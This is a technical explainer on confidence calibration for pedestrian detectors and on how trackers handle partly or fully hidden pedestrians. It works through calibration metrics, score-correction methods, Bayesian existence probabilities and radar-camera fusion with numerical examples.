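A detector is calibrated if about 80% of its detections scored at 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) adds that this should hold for each category and each box position and size. A detector that is calibrated on average but scores pedestrians near the edge of the image too high would fail this stricter test.

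Calibration also depends on what counts as correct. The detected box for the man behind the parked car has an IoU of 0.60 with his labelled box. If the IoU limit is 0.5, all detections like his are correct and should score close to 1, but if the limit is 0.75, they are all false positives and should score close to 0. *Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) gives a general definition that covers both cases, along with a version in which the score should equal the IoU itself, which would make his score 0.60. A calibration result is therefore hard to interpret without its IoU limit, especially for partly hidden people, whose boxes often fit badly.

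### Measuring the error

For classifiers, the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups by score, for example from 0.80 to 0.85, and compares each group's average score with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. A detector's output doesn't include the background boxes it correctly rejected, so nobody can calculate its accuracy from the output alone. Küppers and colleagues use precision instead. Their detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) also groups detections by the position and size of the box:

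D-ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |precision_k − average score_k|

Each group k contains detections with similar scores, box centres, widths and heights. Suppose there are only two groups. In one, 60 detections have an average score of 0.90 and 48 are correct, a precision of 0.80. In the other, 40 detections have an average score of 0.60 and 26 are correct, a precision of 0.65. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

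Finer grouping leaves fewer detections in each group. Five intervals for each of the five quantities make 3,125 groups, many of them almost empty, and Küppers and colleagues ignore any group with fewer than eight detections. The result also changes with the number of groups, so two D-ECE values are comparable only if they use the same grouping. Popordanoska and colleagues avoid groups by comparing each detection with others that have similar scores, giving the closest ones the most weight.

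### Correcting the scores

Engineers can correct a detector's scores without retraining it. They run the detector on labelled images that it hasn't trained on, compare the scores with the outcomes, and fit a function that converts the original scores into corrected ones.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, T:

new score = sigmoid(z / T)

With T = 2, a logit of 4 gives a score of 0.88 instead of 0.98, and a logit of 2 gives 0.73 instead of 0.88. A logit of 0 still gives 0.50, so temperature scaling can't correct a score of 0.5 if only 30% of the detections with that score are correct.

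Logistic calibration, also called Platt scaling, can move that point because it adds a shift:

new score = sigmoid(a × z + b)

*Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues, 2022) derives this form by assuming that the logits of correct and false detections follow two bell curves of equal width. Suppose both kinds are equally common, with average logits of 3 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Then a is (3 − 1) / 1.5² = 0.89, and b is −1.78. A logit of 2, halfway between the averages, gives a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.88, and a logit of 4 gives 0.86 instead of 0.98.

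Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. For example, four equally large groups with scores around 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 might have precisions of 40%, 55%, 51% and 70%. The two middle precisions are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both a new score of 0.53. The resulting step function can follow almost any rising curve, but it takes more data to fit. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for one detector, temperature scaling needed one parameter, logistic calibration two and isotonic regression 330.

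None of these methods steadies a swinging score, because each converts every frame's score separately. If hiding a pedestrian lowers the logit from 3 to 0, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.50. After temperature scaling with T = 2, it falls from 0.82 to 0.50. The swing is smaller, but the score reaches a detection threshold of 0.5 in the same frame.

### How far off detectors are

Küppers and colleagues tested two of the detectors below on COCO in 2020. In 2022 they tested Mask R-CNN on Cityscapes, a dataset of street images. They fitted the correction on images from Münster and Lindau and tested it on images from Frankfurt. The errors in the table come from grouping detections by score alone.

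| Detector and images | IoU limit | Error before correction | Error after logistic calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.6 | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.75 | 32.5% | 1.7% |
| R-FCN, COCO | 0.6 | 11.7% | 1.2% |
| R-FCN, COCO | 0.75 | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Mask R-CNN, Cityscapes | 0.5 | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Mask R-CNN, Cityscapes | 0.75 | 29.5% | 4.4% |

The Cityscapes figures are averages over several categories. For pedestrians, Mask R-CNN was overconfident at every score level, and its error grew towards the edges of the image, where someone stepping off the kerb often first appears.

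Both studies left out detections with scores below 0.3 to keep the many weak candidates from dominating the result. So if a partly hidden pedestrian's score falls from 0.9 to 0.15, their measurements don't cover the lower score.

Some of the overconfidence comes from non-maximum suppression. In *From Black-box to White-box*, Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues (2021) found that Faster R-CNN's scores for people in COCO were fairly well calibrated before this step and highly overconfident after it. One likely reason is that a real person gets many overlapping boxes, while a false detection may have only one. Suppose ten correct boxes around one person and two isolated false boxes all score 0.83. The scores are calibrated, since 10 of the 12 boxes are correct. Non-maximum suppression removes nine of the correct boxes as duplicates, so only one of the three remaining boxes is correct, though each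 still scores 0.83.

RetinaNet, which behaved differently, trains with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples and tends to produce lower scores. It was underconfident before non-maximum suppression, but afterwards it was overconfident below 0.5 and underconfident above. When Schwaiger and colleagues corrected the scores before applying non-maximum suppression, both detectors ended up overconfident. Engineers should therefore fit the correction to the boxes that remain after suppression, since the vehicle uses those.

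Correcting scores based on the score alone can also leave large errors for particular kinds of box. When Küppers and colleagues grouped SSD's detections by score and box size, the error at an IoU limit of 0.6 was 11.4%. Ordinary logistic calibration reduced it only to 10.7%, while a version that also used the box's width and height reduced it to 5.6%.

The 2022 results are less favourable to including position and size in the calibration. They include the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for a correct detection, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. For Mask R-CNN at an IoU limit of 0.5, the Brier score was 0.146 before correction, 0.125 after ordinary logistic calibration and 0.134 with position and size included. The version with position and size did worse than the ordinary one on all three networks, and on RetinaNet at the same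 limit it also did worse than no correction (0.177 against 0.171). It has more parameters to fit, and may have had too few examples of the rarer categories.

### How an average can hide occlusion

Suppose a detector gives 100 detections a score of 0.8, and 80 of them are correct. By the usual measure, the calibration error at this score is zero. But 50 of the detections are of fully visible people and 50 are of people who are half hidden:

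| Detections scored 0.8 | Correct | Precision | Difference from score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of visible people | 46 | 92% | 12 points too low |
| 50 of half-hidden people | 34 | 68% | 12 points too high |
| All 100 | 80 | 80% | none |

The score is too low for the visible people and too high for the half-hidden ones. Temperature scaling, logistic calibration and isotonic regression can't fix this, because they give all 100 detections the same new score.

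The average also depends on the street. If a car with the same detector drives along a row of parked cars where 80% of its detections are of half-hidden people, only 73% of the detections scored at 0.8 are correct, even though the detector's precision on each group is unchanged. A manufacturer who tested calibration on open roads would still find the scores overconfident on this street.

To correct for occlusion, the system would need to estimate it while driving. Onyenweaku and colleagues suggest that a robot could use their occlusion signal, which compares two distance estimates, to widen its uncertainty about a detection. They haven't tested whether this improves calibration.

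No published study appears to measure the calibration of pedestrian detectors by occlusion level, though one may exist. The numbers in the example are therefore only an illustration, and the gap in real detectors could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction. Henriksson and colleagues ran a similar study, recording both scores and accuracy while covering parts of pedestrians. Covering the upper body lowered the mean score more than the mAP. This doesn't show that the detector became too cautious, because mAP doesn't give the share of correct detections at a particular score.

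The robot experiment in *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* suggests the detectors were overconfident, because their confident detections almost never located a heavily hidden object. But one detector, Grounding DINO, often drew a box around the whole cluster of objects. Its average overlap with the target's box was only 0.32 even when the target was fully visible, so some of its errors had little to do with occlusion.

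### People without a score

Calibration describes only the detections a detector makes. Suppose a detector finds 50 objects in a street with 100 pedestrians and gives each object a score of 0.8. If 40 of those objects are pedestrians, the detector is perfectly calibrated at that score even though it missed the other 60 pedestrians.

Küppers and colleagues explain that a correction based only on the detector's output can't include missed objects, because they have no score to correct. This matters most for hidden pedestrians. Even perfect calibration of YOLOv8x for the largely hidden pedestrians in KITTI would leave out the 27% that the detector missed in Onyenweaku and colleagues' tests. Planning software that weighs collision risk by confidence score would have no score for these pedestrians.

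A high detection threshold can make a detector miss more people without affecting its measured calibration. If a detector is calibrated at every score, discarding detections below 0.5 leaves it calibrated above 0.5, but some of the discarded detections may have been real people. Readers therefore need to consider calibration results together with the share of people missed at each occlusion level.

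### Snow, fog and darkness

A correction can stop working when the images change. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested this with PETR, a detector that combines images from six cameras and draws three-dimensional boxes. They fitted their corrections to 40% of the validation images in nuScenes, a dataset of city drives. They then tested the corrections on the remaining images and on versions with artificial snow, fog, motion blur, brightness or darkness at three levels of severity.

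Without correction, the calibration error was 8.6% on normal images and 13.0% on altered ones. Isotonic regression, fitted separately for each category, reduced these figures to 3.0% and 7.4%, so the corrected error was still more than twice as high on altered images. A single correction for all ten categories reduced the error on altered images only to 12.0%.

To improve on this, Beemelmanns and colleagues estimate how familiar each detected object is. PETR describes a possible object with a list of 256 numbers. A second model learns which combinations were common among correct detections in training, and gives unusual combinations a low density. The density then adjusts the correction. For temperature scaling, the formula is

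T_new = T × (1 + γ × tanh(s × d))

where d is how far the density differs from its average in the calibration data, s is a fitted sensitivity and γ limits the change. With γ = 0.2, the temperature can change by at most 20%. If T is 1.5, a logit of 3 normally becomes 0.88. For a very unfamiliar object it becomes 0.84, and for a very familiar one 0.92.

For isotonic regression, density reduced the average error on altered images from 7.4% to 7.2%. The improvement was uneven, as the results for corrections fitted to each category show:

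| Condition | Isotonic regression | With density | Logistic calibration | With density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 7.5% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Fog | 5.9% | 6.9% | 6.6% | 7.0% |
| Motion blur | 6.3% | 6.7% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Brightness | 9.1% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Darkness | 8.4% | 6.5% | 8.9% | 7.0% |

Isotonic regression did better without density in fog and motion blur, although Beemelmanns and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms the ordinary ones. Logistic calibration did slightly better without density in every condition except darkness. If the darkness results are excluded, isotonic regression averages 7.2% without density and 7.4% with it.

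The method did better on a second measure, which compares the score with how close the box is to the object's true position. Using density reduced this error in all five conditions. With isotonic regression, the average fell from 24.3% to 22.2%. Density also reduced the ordinary calibration error from 5.1% to 3.6% when PETR was trained in Boston and tested in Singapore.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for COCO and Cityscapes. They are averages over ten categories and several detection thresholds, and nuScenes detections are judged correct by the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes, not by their IoU. The study doesn't report separate results for pedestrians or occlusion. An unusual view of a half-hidden person might have a low density and so receive a more cautious score, but the study doesn't test this.

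### Missing information and limited training

*Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (Küppers, 2023) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input (for example, from random noise in the image), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

A partly hidden pedestrian can cause two kinds of uncertainty. If a van hides everything except a dark sleeve, the image may not contain enough information to tell a person from a coat on a railing. More training can't recover what the camera didn't record, although a later frame or another camera might capture it. If a person's legs are clearly visible below a hidden torso, the detector may still be uncertain because its training data included few such examples, and more training images could help.

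A single confidence score can't distinguish an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one. A score of 0.4 may come from either, and engineers would need to respond differently to each.

### Estimating uncertainty with several networks

An ensemble consists of several networks that differ, for example, in their random starting values. Their disagreement on the same image gives an estimate of the uncertainty from limited training. Dropout sampling gets a similar effect from one network by running it several times with random parts switched off. Beemelmanns and colleagues used an ensemble of six networks and, for dropout sampling, six runs with 30% switched off in each.

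Both methods need about six times the computation of a single run, and the ensemble also needs six rounds of training. If one run takes 40 milliseconds, six in a row take 240, and a car at 30 mph travels 3.2 m in that time. Running them in parallel avoids the delay but needs more hardware.

Predicted variances are much cheaper because one network produces them in a single run. Along with each coordinate of a box, the network outputs a variance σ², which describes how far off the coordinate may be. Training minimises

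(predicted position − true position)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

For an error of 1 m, this loss is 0.50 if σ is 1 m, 1.31 if σ is 0.5 m and 0.82 if σ is 2 m. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted uncertainty, σ, matches the actual error. σ mainly captures uncertainty that the network could learn to recognise from the image, such as a blurred outline. On an unfamiliar scene, σ itself can be wrong.

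In the PETR tests on normal images, the ensemble and dropout sampling gave disappointing results:

| Method | mAP | Calibration error of the score | Calibration error of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network with predicted variances | 0.383 | 8.6% | 4.4% |
| Ensemble of six | 0.332 | 9.1% | 28.9% |
| Dropout sampling, six runs | 0.369 | 9.5% | 35.9% |

The position error compares how often the true position falls inside a predicted range with how often it should. Zero is perfect and 50% is the worst possible. Temperature scaling reduced the single network's position error further, to 1.7%.

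Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the poor results on the step that merges boxes from the six runs. In crowded scenes, this step often combined boxes from neighbouring objects. Twelve runs worked no better than six. The problem may be smaller on an empty road, but merging is hardest in crowds, where pedestrians often hide each other.

Even a good ensemble can be wrong with high confidence. If five networks each missed 27% of largely hidden people, all five would miss the same person only 0.14% of the time if their errors were independent, but 27% of the time if they always failed for the same reason, such as a van hiding nearly everything. Real ensembles fall somewhere in between because their networks share the same image and usually the same training data, as did the five detectors that all failed to recognise the stop sign in Vassilev and colleagues' 25 mph drive.

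## How the vehicle combines detections over time

Networks that process the same image can all miss the same hidden person, but the next image may show more of that person. At 20 frames per second, a camera takes ten images in half a second, and a pedestrian who is barely visible in three of them may be easy to detect in the other seven. The tracker combines detections from successive frames, so it can keep tracking a pedestrian when the confidence score briefly collapses. However, it usually reports a new person later than the detector does, and it may keep reporting someone who is no longer there.

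### Predict, match and correct

In each frame, the tracker predicts where every known object should be, matches the new detections to these predictions and corrects its estimates. It then starts tracks for unmatched detections and deletes tracks that have gone too long without a match.

The tracker normally predicts each person's position by assuming that they keep their speed and direction. At 20 frames per second, someone crossing the road at 1.5 m/s should be 7.5 cm farther along in the next frame. To match detections to tracks, the tracker compares the predicted boxes with the detected ones, for example by their overlap (IoU), and chooses the set of pairs with the best total score. A test called gating rules out pairs that are too far apart given the uncertainty of the prediction. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes gating for robots that map their surroundings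 and calls matching the most fragile part of many such systems.

The correction usually comes from a Kalman filter, which averages the prediction and the detection according to their uncertainty:

new position = predicted position + K × (detected position − predicted position)

K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the detection. If the tracker predicts that a pedestrian is 2.00 m from the kerb, the detector places her at 2.20 m and R is three times P, then K is 0.25 and the new estimate is 2.05 m. Each missed frame increases P. Once P equals R, the same detection would move the estimate to 2.10 m.

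Matching is hardest when one pedestrian walks past another, because a detection may fit both tracks. *Pedestrian Tracking by Probabilistic Data Association and Correspondence Embeddings* (2019) updates each track with all the plausible detections, weighted by their probability, instead of choosing one. If a detection at 2.2 m has a 70% chance of belonging to a track and one at 2.6 m has 30%, the combined position is 2.32 m, though there may be no pedestrian there.

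Many trackers also compare appearance, such as the colour of a coat. But when a car hides most of a person, the box contains mainly the car, and storing the car's appearance would spoil later comparisons. The tracker in *Visual Multi-Object Tracking with Re-Identification and Occlusion Handling* (2024) therefore averages a person's appearance over many detections and leaves that average unchanged when there is no detection.

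### Starting a track

A detector with a 5% chance per frame of a false alarm at a particular spot produces about one false alarm per second there. A tracker that accepted every detection would create many tracks of people who don't exist. Most trackers therefore treat a new track as tentative and confirm it only after M detections in N frames.

If a track is confirmed after three detections in five frames, independent false alarms would meet this rule in only 0.12% of five-frame periods. A pedestrian detected in 90% of frames would meet it 99% of the time, but a half-hidden pedestrian detected in 40% of frames would meet it only 32% of the time. The rule therefore removes nearly all false alarms but also delays confirmation of most pedestrians who are hard to see. Even three detections in a row take 0.1 s from first to last, during which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 m.

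Some systems wait longer. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) outputs a track only once it has at least five detections and is at least 0.5 s old. A car at 30 mph travels 6.7 m in that half second. Such a delay may suit tracking vehicles that are visible from far away on a highway, but it would be dangerous when a child steps out from behind a van.

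A single missed frame can also make the wait longer if it resets the count. *ModTrack* (2026) subtracts one from the count instead. If the detector finds a pedestrian in three frames, misses them in the next and finds them in two more, a count that resets ends at two, while ModTrack's ends at four.

### Keeping a track

Trackers often need less evidence to keep a track than to start one. Suppose a pedestrian scores 0.70, 0.52, 0.48, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.60 in six successive frames. With a single threshold of 0.5, the detection would disappear and reappear twice. If a track needs 0.6 to start but only 0.3 to continue, it lasts through all six frames.

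The same idea works with other measures. A tracker in *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) counts how many recent cycles produced a measurement, and requires a higher count to confirm a track than to keep it. *The Integrated Probabilistic Data Association Filter Adapted to Lie Groups* (2021) confirms a track when the estimated probability that it is real is above one limit, rejects it when the probability is below a lower one, and waits for more measurements in between.

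When a tracker gets no detection, it can continue the track on predictions alone, which engineers call coasting. The night-time highway tracker coasts confirmed tracks for up to 0.5 s and tentative ones for up to 0.2 s. A pedestrian who walks behind a 5 m long van at 1.5 m/s is hidden for 3.3 s, so that tracker would delete the track and have to confirm the person again when they reappear.

Longer coasting preserves the track but makes its position less reliable. If the pedestrian stops behind the van, the predicted position is 0.75 m too far ahead after half a second and 1.5 m too far ahead after one second. When the person reappears, the new detection may be too far from the predicted position to match, and the tracker then has two tracks for one pedestrian. If the person went into a house instead, the tracker is still tracking someone who is no longer there.

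As a compromise, a tracker can keep a lost track without treating it as certain. *Domain-Knowledge-Aided Airborne Ground Moving Targets Tracking* (2023) describes a tracker that follows objects on the ground from an aircraft. It returns a lost track to tentative status and keeps predicting the object's position for a set time. If the object reappears within that time and the existence probability is high enough, the tracker confirms the track again. A system that discards the history has to estimate the object's speed and direction again, a problem that also arose in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

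### Continuing a track with weak detections

A detection with a score of 0.3 is poor evidence of a new pedestrian, but it is much better evidence if a pedestrian was in the same place a frame earlier. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ByteTrack*, used this to recover people whose scores had dropped. Their tracker processes the boxes in two steps:

1. It matches boxes that score above 0.6 with the predicted positions of existing tracks.
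2. It matches the weaker boxes with the tracks that are still unmatched, using only the overlap of the boxes.

ByteTrack starts new tracks from unmatched strong boxes and discards unmatched weak ones as background. In one published example, a person's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 during an occlusion. A tracker that ignores boxes scoring below 0.5 would lose the person, but ByteTrack keeps the track because both weak boxes lie where it predicted. Appearance worked less well than overlap for matching weak boxes, probably because they often contain an obstacle or a blurred image.

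Zhang and colleagues compared ByteTrack's method with SORT, a simpler tracker that uses the same kind of motion prediction but discards weak boxes. On MOT17, a set of pedestrian videos, ByteTrack's method cut identity switches, where a person's track changes to a different identity, from 291 to 159. The overall tracking score, which also counts missed people and false positives, rose from 74.6 to 76.6. The method also depended less on the choice of threshold, since a box just below the threshold could still continue a track.

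The benefit of using weak boxes is harder to judge in driving video. On BDD100K, a large driving dataset, the overall score was 30.9 for SORT and 39.4 for ByteTrack's method without appearance matching. But the weak boxes don't account for the whole difference, because Zhang and colleagues had also switched off their own method's Kalman filter, which worked badly on this dataset. Identity switches rose from 10,067 with SORT to 27,902 with ByteTrack's method. Adding appearance matching to the first step reduced them to 9,140 and raised the score to 45.5.

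The filter had trouble because BDD100K combines large camera movements with a low frame rate. Suppose a car turns at 20 degrees per second and the tracker receives five images per second. With the camera that Dollár and colleagues used, a person standing still shifts 70 pixels between images, while the box around someone 18 m away is only about 40 pixels wide. The predicted and detected boxes would not overlap. A vehicle can reduce this problem by measuring its own movement and tracking people by their position on the road instead of in the image.

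*Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes a similar rule in SimpleTrack, a three-dimensional tracker that uses low-confidence detections to continue existing tracks. *ByteTrackV2* (2023) extends ByteTrack to three-dimensional tracking.

Weak boxes can extend a track but can't start one, so under ByteTrack's default settings, a pedestrian who emerges from behind a van and scores 0.55 in every frame is never tracked. Weak boxes can also continue a track on the wrong object. If a pedestrian walks away from a litter bin that scores 0.2 as a person, ByteTrack may assign the pedestrian's track to the bin. ByteTrack keeps a lost track for 30 frames but leaves it out of its output during that time, so planning software that relied on this output would not receive the hidden person's predicted position.

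Zhang and colleagues also filled gaps in finished tracks by drawing a path between the last box before an occlusion and the first one after it. This raised the MOT17 score from 76.6 to 78.3. A vehicle can't use this method while deciding whether to brake, because the method needs detections that haven't happened yet.

### What a missed detection proves

Counting rules treat every missed detection alike. However, a miss is strong evidence that no one is there if the detector would almost certainly have found a person, but weak evidence if a car would hide most of the person's body. A tracker can account for this difference by using an existence probability, which is the estimated probability that a tracked object is there.

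Let r be the existence probability before a new frame. P_D is the probability that the detector finds the person if they are there, and P_F is the probability of a false alarm at that spot if nobody is. An empty result can come about in two ways:

- The person is there and the detector misses them, with a probability of r × (1 − P_D).
- Nobody is there and there is no false alarm, with a probability of (1 − r) × (1 − P_F).

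Bayes' rule divides the probability of a missed person by the total probability of an empty result:

new r = r × (1 − P_D) / [r × (1 − P_D) + (1 − r) × (1 − P_F)]

Take a track with an existence probability of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the tracker assumes that the detector finds visible people 90% of the time, one miss gives

0.95 × 0.10 / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.67

Repeating the calculation from 0.67 gives 0.17 after a second miss. If the tracker takes into account that the person is half hidden and assumes a detection rate of 40%, the same two misses have much less effect:

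| | Assumed detection rate 90% | Assumed detection rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the misses | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| After one miss | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| After two misses | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| After a new detection | 0.79 | 0.98 |

A probability of 0.95 that a pedestrian is present equals odds of 19 to 1. Each miss multiplies the odds by (1 − P_D) / (1 − P_F), where P_D is the detection rate and P_F is the false-alarm rate, here 5%. This factor is about 0.11 when the detection rate is 90% and 0.63 when it is 40%. The probability therefore drops below 0.5 at the second consecutive miss with the 90% rate and at the seventh with the 40% rate. Each detection multiplies the odds by P_D / P_F, which is 18 at the 90% rate and 8 at the 40% rate.

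To use the lower detection rate, the tracker must estimate how visible the person is. *Measurement-wise Occlusion in Multi-object Tracking* (2018) shows that one common approach amounts to multiplying the normal detection rate by the probability that the person is visible. A normal rate of 90% and a 44% chance of being visible give about 40%. The paper also describes a problem with several obstacles. If two cars each hide half of a person, multiplying the two visible shares gives 25%, whether the cars hide the same half and leave 50% visible or hide different halves and leave nothing visible.

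The position of the obstacle is uncertain too. In *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection*, Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025) average the detection rate over where the other tracked objects might be and whether they are present. For example, if a moving van has a 30% chance of blocking the view, and the detection rate is 5% behind the van and 90% otherwise, the average is 64.5%. A miss would then lower the existence probability from 0.95 to 0.88. Krejčí and colleagues report that their tracker outperformed comparable methods on video. Their model covers only tracked objects that hide one another, so a hedge or wall would have to be added separately.

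When a van hides someone completely, a missed detection gives no evidence about whether they are there. The detection rate in the formula should then equal the false-alarm rate, which keeps the existence probability at 0.95 however many frames pass. To keep tracks from lasting forever, trackers add a survival probability, the chance that the person is still in the area in the next frame. At 98% per frame, the existence probability would fall from 0.95 to 0.63 in one second. A higher survival probability would preserve tracks of hidden pedestrians for longer, but also tracks of people who had left.

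### When several misses have one cause

The formula treats each frame as new evidence. But a van usually blocks the view for several frames in a row, so ten frames without a detection may provide little more evidence than one.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a van hides the person for the whole period, and the detection rate is 5% if it does and 75% if it doesn't. The average is 40%, as in the earlier example. A tracker that applies this average to each frame separately lowers the existence probability from 0.95 to 0.66 after five misses and to 0.16 after ten. The correct value is about 0.90 in both cases. The first five misses nearly rule out a person in plain view but not one hidden behind the van, so five more barely change the probability.

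Errors with a shared cause can also make a tracker too confident. A life-size advertisement of a person that looks real in one frame will probably look real in the next. With a starting probability of 0.01 and odds that rise by a factor of 18 per detection, three detections of the advertisement raise the existence probability to 0.98. If the second and third detections add no new information, the probability should stay at 0.15, its value after the first. The rule of three detections in five frames fails for the same reason, since its 0.12% rate of false tracks holds only if false alarms are independent.

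A tracker can reduce the problem by estimating its cause as well as tracking the person. For example, it can track a van and calculate which area the van hides. Adding a sensor that fails for different reasons than the camera can also help.

### Radar behind parked cars

Radar can sometimes detect a pedestrian who is completely hidden from the camera, because some of its waves bounce off the ground beneath a parked car. These reflections are weaker and less frequent than direct ones. Palffy, Kooij and Gavrila (2023), in *Detecting darting out pedestrians with occlusion aware sensor fusion*, combined radar with a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing the images from two lenses.

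Their system outlines parked vehicles in the camera image and marks the area behind each one as hidden. It then expects different numbers of detections from a pedestrian in the open and a pedestrian in the hidden area. It models these numbers with a Poisson distribution, so an expected number λ gives a probability of e^(−λ) that the sensor detects nothing:

| Sensor | Expected detections per update, visible | Expected detections per update, hidden | Chance of none, visible | Chance of none, hidden |
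|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1 | 0.1 | 37% | 90% |
| Radar | 1.5 | 0.3 | 22% | 74% |

For comparison, the team ran a "naive" version that uses the numbers for visible pedestrians everywhere. When the possible pedestrian is behind a car, an empty radar update reduces the odds that someone is there to 0.22 times their previous value in the naive version, but only to 0.74 times in the occlusion-aware one.

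The system represents possible pedestrians with about 1,000 points, called particles, each with its own position and speed. One extra particle represents the possibility that nobody is there. Each update changes the particles' weights, whether or not it contains a detection. The probability that a pedestrian is present is the total weight of all particles except the extra one. The system also checks whether each detection is plausible. If a pedestrian is behind a low car, the camera should detect a head and shoulders, not a whole body, and the radar's speed measurement should match the particle's movement.

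Palffy and colleagues tested this on 501 recordings from Delft, the Netherlands, with 15 people and more than 100 parked vehicles. The pedestrian walked out from behind a parked vehicle in 249 recordings and stayed behind it in the other 252. The test car averaged 4 m/s, about 14 km/h.

When people walked out, naive fusion of camera and radar brought the average existence probability to 0.5 sooner than the camera alone did, by 0.11 s. The occlusion-aware system reached that level another 0.15 s sooner, for a total gain of 0.26 s. This gain was 0.30 s for people behind cars but only 0.12 s for people behind vans, perhaps because vans are longer and let less of the radar signal through underneath. About 68% of the individual recordings showed some gain.

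In 0.26 s, the car travels about 1 m at the test speed and would travel 3.5 m at 30 mph. But the system only considered the area up to 14 m ahead of the car, which is about half the dry stopping distance at 30 mph. Whether the gain would hold at greater distances is unknown.

*Occlusion aware sensor fusion for early crossing pedestrian detection* (Pálffy, Kooij and Gavrila, 2019) reports similar results from the team's earlier set of 83 recordings. When pedestrians were behind cars, the estimated probability that a pedestrian was present reached 0.8 about 0.3 s earlier with occlusion-aware fusion than with the camera alone, and 0.12 s earlier than with naive fusion. The estimated position was also more accurate while the person was still hidden.

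In both studies, the team gives two reasons why accounting for occlusion helps. When an area is hidden, a missing detection is weaker evidence that no pedestrian is there, and a detection is stronger evidence that one is. The published formulas support the first reason better than the second. A radar reflection whose position is ten times more likely for a pedestrian than for noise multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by about 34 in the naive version and 23 in the occlusion-aware one. If the next update contains no detection, the combined factors are 7.5 and 17. The occlusion-aware version ends with the higher factor because the empty update lowers its odds less.

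It also starts from a higher probability. The 2019 settings assume a 20% chance per update that a pedestrian enters the area and a 95% chance that one already there stays. Without any evidence, these settings would bring the existence probability to 0.8. In a simulated open area, updates with no detection kept it at 0.021, but such updates have much less effect on the area behind a parked car. Some of the time gained may therefore come from assigning a higher probability to the area behind any parked car, rather than from detecting a person earlier.

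Every recording in the 2023 study had a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle, so the tests don't show how high the probability rises when nobody is there. The recordings of people who stayed behind the parked vehicle are a partial check. In these, the system's estimated probability that the pedestrian would step into the road rose slightly as the car approached but remained low. On a street with 50 parked cars, even a small rise at each one could matter, depending on how the moving car responds.

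The calculation also assumes that camera and radar errors are independent given the pedestrian's true position and speed. But the camera also supplies the map of hidden areas, so if it misses a parked car, the system wrongly expects both sensors to detect a pedestrian behind that car as often as one in full view. Radar also can't pass under a wall or any other obstacle that has no gap beneath it.

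### Networks that remember earlier frames

A tracker usually works with the detector's final boxes, so it can't use evidence that the detector discarded. If a pedestrian's leg produces a faint response in one frame and a shoulder produces one in the next, each may be too weak for a detection. Some networks therefore keep the feature maps from earlier frames and combine them with the current ones before detecting objects.

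To combine features from different frames, the network has to match those that belong to the same place or object, because both the car and the people around it move between frames. Many networks use the car's measured movement to shift the stored features, and learn how other objects move. If the alignment is wrong, the old features may blur the pedestrian or leave a trace where the person used to be.

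*Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents OccLinker, an add-on designed to reduce flicker in occupancy networks. These networks divide the space around the car into small cubes called voxels and assign each a category such as road, car, pedestrian or empty. When detection of a pedestrian flickers, the voxels at the pedestrian's position switch between pedestrian and another category.

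OccLinker leaves the original network unchanged. It stores that network's features from one or more earlier frames, which are half a second apart, and subtracts images taken between them to find out what has moved. An attention mechanism compares both kinds of information with the current features and produces a correction for each voxel:

new probabilities = softmax(original logits + correction)

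Because the correction acts on the logits, earlier frames can restore a pedestrian whom the current image barely shows.

In one example, roadside vegetation repeatedly hides part of a pedestrian walking along a pavement. SurroundOcc, which uses only the current frame, loses the pedestrian in frames 7 and 9. BEVDet4D-Occ, which merges features from earlier frames, loses the pedestrian in frame 8. SurroundOcc with OccLinker keeps the pedestrian in all five frames shown. Yu and colleagues chose this example themselves, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

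The average improvements were smaller. In the table, accuracy is the mean IoU between the predicted and labelled voxels of each category, and consistency is based on the share of voxels around moving objects that keep their category from one frame to the next. The two networks ran on different benchmarks, so only the before-and-after values for the same network are comparable.

| Network | Accuracy, all categories | Accuracy, moving objects | Consistency, moving objects |
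|---|---|---|---|
| SurroundOcc | 20.3% | 18.4% | 58.3 |
| SurroundOcc with OccLinker | 20.7% | 18.3% | 60.6 |
| ViewFormer | 40.5% | 33.7% | 67.3 |
| ViewFormer with OccLinker | 41.3% | 34.3% | 70.1 |

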